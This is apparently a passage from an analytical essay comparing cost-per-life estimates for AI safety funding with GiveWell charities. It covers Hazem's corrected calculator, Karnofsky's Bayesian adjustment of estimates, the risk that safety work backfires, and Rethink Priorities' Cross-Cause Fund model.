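A third approach is to ask how much risk would disappear if the world did twice as much safety work. An early example is the interactive tool in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, which uses a method devised by Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adapted his work to compare AI safety with preparing for a collapse of the electricity supply. It found that AI safety would save the life of someone alive today for $16 to $12,000, compared with GiveWell's range at the time of $900 to $7,000.

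The same researchers repeated the range in a 2022 paper on emergency food supplies and described the inputs in more detail. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, combined two estimates of the risk from AI, which average out at about 5.4%. They expected 500 people to be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and guessed that doubling the work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Because of diminishing returns, the first person added counts for 1.4 times the average of the 500 extra people, and each person who joins now leads to 2.3 people in the eventual community. Multiplying these averages gives the effect of one career:

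5.4% × (3% / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.001%, or 10 microdooms

In the paper's model, a career costs $6 million and a catastrophe kills 9 billion people, so the reduction in risk costs about $64 per life saved. As the paper acknowledges, this leaves out the cost of the other researchers whom the first one brings in. Paying for all 2.3 careers, including the first, would raise the cost to about $147 per life.

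Denkenberger and Sandberg's team had no reason to overstate the value of AI safety work, since their paper argues that emergency food is a better investment. But the 3% figure is a guess, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. If every other input stays at its average, the cost per life saved is $1,900 at 0.1% and $19 at 10%.

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that works in a similar way. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, was choosing between a career in AI safety and starting companies to fund donations. Hazem wanted a lower limit on the value of safety work, and so tried to pick modest numbers:

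| Input | Default value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Cut in that risk for each doubling of safety research | 5% |
| Research by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years |
| Research by one new graduate before AGI arrives | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share of the graduate's work that a replacement would not have done | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |

The graduate contributes so little because Hazem expected to start work in 2029 and expected AGI around 2033, which leaves 3.6 years of work, mostly at a beginner's productivity. By the calculator's estimate, those years would do as much good as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, at $4,000 per life saved. After an adjustment for short timelines, the graduate would have to donate about $5.1 million a year to do as much good.

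Most of this value comes from people who don't exist yet. Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. Hazem counted half of them, assuming a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Adding the 8 billion people alive now gives about 90 billion.

If only present lives count, the $5.1 million falls to about $450,000 a year. The graduate saves about 300 present lives in expectation, which at a cost of $100,000 a year is about $1,200 per life.

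The 5% per doubling came from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%. Hazem was less confident in this number than in any other and wrote that nobody had measured it. The 30% was also a judgment call.

### What short timelines do to a GiveWell donation

Hazem also adjusted the other side of the comparison, because saving a child may be worth less if AGI is close. The calculator has three scenarios:

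| Scenario | Chance | Value that a GiveWell donation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% |

The weighted average is 74%, which raises GiveWell's cost per life from $4,000 to $5,400. In the catastrophe scenario, a child saved at age two dies at about four, so the donation adds two years of life instead of 58. The calculator gives this scenario such a low probability that it hardly affects the result.

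Nearly all of the reduction comes from the good scenario, where AI ends malaria and extreme poverty within a few years and the child "would have been saved anyway". That is true only of deaths that would have happened after the AI arrived. A cure in 2033 can't save a child who would have died of malaria in 2030, and a child saved by a net may live a longer and richer life than GiveWell assumes if the cure comes. The adjustment therefore makes sense for money spent after AGI arrives, but not for nets that prevent deaths before then. Without the adjustment, the graduate would have to donate $3.8 million a year instead of $5.1 million.

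In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, pointed out a much larger problem. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% chance of catastrophe to the group, whose published estimate in 2022 was 25%. The calculator also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when AGI would arrive, but that forecast didn't exist. The group's real forecast was three years older.

Hazem didn't know where the 0.75% came from and probably hadn't checked it while using Anthropic's Claude to find sources. The post had been public for almost six weeks. Hazem added a correction at the top, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

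The correction makes safety work look 33 times better. If everything else stays the same, the matching donation rises to about $170 million a year and the cost per present life falls to about $36. The 74% hardly changes, because a GiveWell donation loses most of its value whether AGI goes well or badly.

### The share of risk that safety work removes

Four of these estimates separate the size of the risk from the share of it that safety work removes. The table below scales the effects in proportion to $1 billion of spending.

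| Estimate | Assumed risk from AI | Share removed by $1 billion | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange | 0.4% | 2% | $1,560 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% | 1% | $12,500 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 5.4% | 3.2% | $64 |
| Hazem, as published | 0.75% | 1.4% | $1,200 |
| Hazem, with the corrected risk | 25% | 1.4% | $36 |

The shares differ by a factor of about three, even though the assumed risks differ by a factor of 250. This agreement is weak evidence, because each share rests on a round number that somebody chose (1%, 1%, 3% and 5%). People often start with a few percent when guessing at something they can't observe.

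Surveys and forecasts at least give estimates of the size of the risk. Hazem cites a tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts in the field put it at 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%.

To match GiveWell's $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion of safety work has to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, as the researchers estimate, the money has to remove only 0.05% of it, far less than any share in the table. If the risk is 0.38%, as the forecasters estimate, the money has to remove about 0.7% of it, slightly less than the lowest guess.

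One forum post estimated the value of delaying AGI instead of the risk a dollar removes. It assumed a 10% chance that AGI would cause extinction and rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, so a day's delay would add about a billion days of life in expectation. GiveWell's charities were buying a day of life for about $0.50, which made the delay worth $500 million. With a population of 8 billion, it would be worth $400 million. A commenter replied that nobody had a project ready to turn $500 million into a day's delay. Using the method still requires a guess about how much delay a dollar buys.

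A randomized trial to measure the share of risk removed would require several worlds with different amounts of safety work, as Sempere notes in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He suggests looking at intermediate results instead, for example by comparing applicants whom a research fellowship only just accepted with those it only just rejected. That comparison could show how many additional researchers the fellowship produces per dollar, but a donor would still have to guess how much risk each of them removes.

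## Are these numbers reliable enough to act on?

By many of the estimates above, AI safety work is tens or hundreds of times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, but each estimate relies on a guess about what the work achieves. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, that donors should adjust such estimates downward, even when the people who make them are unbiased.

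### Guesses and measurements

Karnofsky starts from what a donor believes before seeing an estimate, which statisticians call a prior. Few charities are far better than the best ones already known. When an estimate puts a charity far above those, error is often the more likely explanation. The donor should therefore adjust the estimate towards the prior, and adjust less reliable estimates more.

An example in powers of ten shows the size of the effect. Suppose a donor expects a typical project to be about as good as GiveWell's charities, with a standard deviation of 1. That puts about two-thirds of projects between a tenth of GiveWell's level and ten times it. If an estimate claims an advantage of *a* powers of ten and has a typical error of *e*, and both distributions are bell curves on this scale, then:

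adjusted advantage = a / (1 + e²)

| | Claimed advantage | Typical error | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 100 times (a = 2) | factor of 100 (e = 2) | 2.5 times |
| Measurement | 10 times (a = 1) | factor of 3 (e = 0.5) | 6.3 times |

After adjustment, the measured project has the higher median, although the original estimate for the guess was ten times as high. But the guess still has a wide spread, and its small chance of a huge success raises its expected value to about 21 times GiveWell's level, compared with 11 for the measured project. In this example, a donor who wants the best typical result would choose the measured project, while one who wants to maximize expected value would choose the guess.

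*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply on LessWrong, argued that the case for existential risk work survives adjustments of this kind. The result depends heavily on the prior. If the donor expects a typical project to be a hundred times worse than GiveWell's charities, the same guess falls to a sixteenth of GiveWell's level, and even its expected value is only about half that level. If the donor keeps the first prior but doubles its standard deviation, the guess keeps a tenfold advantage. No data can show which prior is right for AI safety, since nobody has measured how much risk any past project removed.

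Health charities do have such data, and they show how much a cost per life can change when it is checked. GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on a charity that claimed a $10 malaria net could save a life. The economist Jeffrey Sachs allowed for the children who would have survived anyway, and his figures implied $200. GiveWell's own average for nets is now $5,500, or 550 times the charity's claim. In 2011 GiveWell also checked one estimate in a standard reference work on global health and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. It would not be surprising to find an error of that size in an AI safety estimate, which has had far less checking.

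GiveWell is cautious about its own figures too. It thinks published studies often describe unusually well-run programs in unusually suitable places, and it corrects for this with rough calculations. It also gives weight to a charity's track record and to the strength of the evidence, partly because of the adjustment Karnofsky described. It still considers the estimates useful for finding large differences between programs.

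Karnofsky returned to the problem in 2014 by contrasting two ways of deciding. In "sequence thinking", a donor makes a best guess at each step, multiplies the guesses and acts on the result. In "cluster thinking", the donor looks at the choice from several angles and limits the weight of each, however extreme its result. An estimate that AI safety is 100 times better would then be one consideration, alongside the quality of the evidence and the record of the people doing the work. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was good for finding ideas and cluster thinking was better for choosing what to do. Despite his doubts, he still funded speculative work, and later led Open Philanthropy as it became the largest funder of AI safety.

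### Work that backfires

Safety work could do harm, and shrinking an estimate of its benefit doesn't account for that, because the result is still a benefit. Michael Dickens, who doubted that anyone could match GiveWell's rigor in this field, has also raised the possibility that safety work speeds up AI development. For example, research that makes an AI system follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell, and the company can spend the extra income on building a more powerful system.

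Suppose a project either removes some risk or adds the same amount. If the chance that it helps is g, its expected benefit is the full benefit multiplied by 2g − 1. A project that would save lives at $1,250 each if it were sure to help needs a 62.5% chance of helping to match GiveWell's $5,000 per life. At $33 per life, the median from Sempere's simulation, it needs only 50.3%. For the most favorable estimates, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the work is more likely to help than to harm. If a donor puts the chance of helping below 50%, they should expect the project to do net harm and shouldn't fund it, however little it costs.

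People who know the field disagree about whether AI risk work has so far done good or ill. Nick Laing called the question "hotly debated" in a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement of a new fund. A donor who minds causing harm more than failing to help needs a higher chance of helping to justify giving. If harms count five times as much as benefits of the same size, that chance has to exceed 83%.

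### Estimates that lean on one another

A dozen rough estimates that agree would be stronger evidence than one, provided people made them independently. Zhang worried about information cascades, in which people adopt each other's numbers until a guess looks like a consensus. Thomas Kwa, another forum contributor, has since derived prices from Zhang's. SoGive and Kiely also reused other people's numbers.

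Under the formula above, the adjusted advantage depends heavily on whether the estimates are independent. Suppose six people each estimate that AI safety is 100 times as good as GiveWell, each with a typical error of a factor of 100. If their errors are independent, the average is much more reliable than any one estimate, and the adjusted advantage is 16 times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 4 times. If five of them copied the sixth, it is 2.5 times, the same as for a single estimate. Real estimates probably fall somewhere between independence and copying, because the people making them read the same forums and often ask the same experts.

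### Small chances of enormous stakes

An argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast benefit can justify almost anything. With 10^24 future lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives, so a donor would have to drop every other cause for a project that will almost certainly fail. Someone could then invent a project with an even larger benefit, and the donor would have to switch again.

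Counting only people alive today removes most of this problem, because at most 8 billion lives are at stake. To match GiveWell's cost per life saved, $1 billion of safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000. Governments pay for reductions in risk this small when they make roads safer. A $5,000 donation would have to lower the chance by 1 in 8 billion, which is the donor's share of a larger effort.

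Unlike a road safety program, however, the AI spending usually saves nobody. If it only just matches GiveWell's cost per life saved, $1 billion spent this way has a 39,999 in 40,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. The same money would save about 200,000 lives through GiveWell's charities. The two options have the same expected value, but a donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone has good reason to prefer GiveWell's charities.

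### Putting the doubts into the model

Rethink Priorities has tried to include these objections in its calculations. In 2023 it found that, for a risk-neutral donor, a project would be ten times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation if it reduced existential risk by 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, which is about $830 per life saved among people alive today. If nets save a life for $5,000, a tenfold advantage implies that preventing extinction is worth about 13 billion lives, so the result doesn't depend on counting many more lives than the present population.

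Risk aversion can help or hurt the case for AI safety, depending on what the donor wants to avoid. Rethink Priorities' work on the subject, quoted under its launch post, separates three attitudes:

- A donor who most wants to prevent the worst states of the world will usually give extra weight to reducing extinction risk.
- A donor who dislikes achieving nothing, or doing harm, will give it less.
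- A donor who distrusts unknown probabilities will also lean towards GiveWell, whose estimates have more evidence behind them.

In May 2026 the organization launched its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. These include GiveWell's All Grants Fund, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, and funds that work on lead poisoning, farmed animals, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. To choose the split, the model scores each fund under several "worldviews", which are sets of answers to questions such as how much animals matter, how much the far future matters and how to treat risk.

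Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example, using data from March 2026, of a worldview that gives no weight to animals and counts effects more than 500 years away at 10% of their value. The model's inputs are the amounts of good done per $1 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. GiveWell's fund saves about 13,000 years of life per $1 million, or $77 per year of life, close to the $83 calculated earlier. Including lower disability and higher incomes brings its score to about 20,000. The AI fund's score implies about 10^31 years of life per $1 million, nearly all of them more than 500 years away.

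The example then changes only the donor's attitude to risk. An "upside skeptical" donor gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1% weight to those at the 99th, and no weight to those at or above the 99.9th.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
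| AI safety | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score barely moves, while the other three become negative. The AI fund's score falls especially far. Its best 2.5% of outcomes contribute roughly 2.8 × 10^31, and the rest of the distribution cancels about 96% of that. If those best outcomes were 4% less valuable, even a risk-neutral donor would expect the fund to do harm. The positive score for AI safety is therefore a relatively small difference between two very large guesses, and a modest change to either would reverse it.

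AI safety doesn't come first in the risk-neutral column either. The first $10 million goes to biosecurity. Because of diminishing returns, a $100 million budget is split 60 to 40 between biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and the AI fund gets nothing at either budget.

### Combining worldviews

Suppose a donor with $10 million is unsure which attitude to risk is right, and is 80% confident in the upside-skeptical view and 20% confident in the risk-neutral view. One method divides the money in those proportions, so $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. Another averages each fund's scores, weighted by the donor's confidence in each view, and gives everything to the fund with the highest average. Biosecurity then gets all $10 million, because 20% of 10^31 is still an enormous number.

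This is the tiny-probability problem again, and whether it arises depends largely on the method used. With the scores in the table, averaging favors biosecurity over GiveWell for anyone with more than about 4% credence in the risk-neutral view. For the AI fund, the threshold is about 96%, because its losses under the skeptical view are so large.

At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund used 14 worldviews and took a weighted average of the results from nine ways of combining them. Five of the worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that the organization favors methods that simulate bargaining among worldviews over the budget, so that one extreme view can't control all of it. This limits each view's influence much as cluster thinking does.

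Animal welfare received the largest share at launch, 46%. In August, a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement wrote that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and AI risk about a third of the fund. If animals still had 46%, human welfare would have about 18%, and almost nothing would be left for biosecurity and nuclear weapons unless the commenter's third included them, which seems likely. In that case, catastrophic risks as a group would be getting about twice as much as human welfare, and AI safety would be getting only part of that.

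The recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million. In its first round, the fund Rethink Priorities runs distributed just over $700,000.

### The discount for AI

Like Hazem's calculator, the model marks down non-AI causes in case AI soon transforms the world. At launch it cut the scores of all the non-AI funds by 40%. When Chris Leong, a forum commenter, asked where the figure came from, Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, and had combined their answers with his own judgment.

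The 40% cut mattered less than Leong expected. Davis said that raising it to 90% sent little extra money to AI safety and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, since the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The worked example suggests why. For an upside-skeptical donor, a 90% cut leaves GiveWell with a score of about 2,000, still far above the AI fund's score, which stays negative because doubts about other causes don't make a donor more willing to bet on AI safety. For a risk-neutral donor, the same cut lowers biosecurity's score to 1.12 × 10^30, still just ahead of the AI fund's 1.10 × 10^30.

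By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had revised much of the model. Its *Methodology* now describes six ways of combining worldviews instead of nine. The new version replaces the single discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. A separate step accounts for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short. The model also counts years lived by people born later separately from years saved for people already alive, so a donor who cares only about present lives can now leave out future people without also ignoring everything that happens after a certain date.

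Some of the most important inputs are still guesses. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move large parts of the budget, so its *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the split among those three causes than in the rest of the allocation. At launch, the estimates of far-future benefits also assumed that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Laura Duffy, a researcher on the project, acknowledged in the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement that this may be wrong. If the danger never falls, humanity is unlikely to survive for most of the 10^31 years.

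Publishing a single allocation can make the result look more exact than it is. Rethink Priorities concedes that "many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible," but a fund has to decide where each dollar goes.

### Who chooses the inputs

Laing was most concerned about the people making these choices. He had asked Anthropic's Claude to rank the research team's interests and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He thought their backgrounds could skew the result, because the model involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. He also worried about groupthink, because no other organization was doing comparable work.

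Davis answered that he wouldn't call any effective altruist organization, including his own, unbiased on this question, and that this was a reason to publish the assumptions. He said the people Laing had listed weren't the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. Supporters of each cause had complained to him that the model favored the others. He asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong. Laing still thought the team's makeup mattered, but he welcomed Davis's final reply.

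Financial ties are another possible source of bias. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, whose AI and nuclear funds are in the model, and has done paid research for GiveWell. Rethink Priorities says it analyzes every fund independently.

Davis's request for specific criticism is fair, and such criticism can work. When Leong asked about the 40%, the answer exposed a weak input, which the organization later replaced. But Davis also said that the effects of some inputs are hard to trace through the model. He meant that staff would find it hard to steer the result, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to find the inputs that matter. A sensitivity analysis would help outsiders by showing how the split responds when the inputs change. Rethink Priorities promised one at launch, and in November it was still working on a more advanced version.
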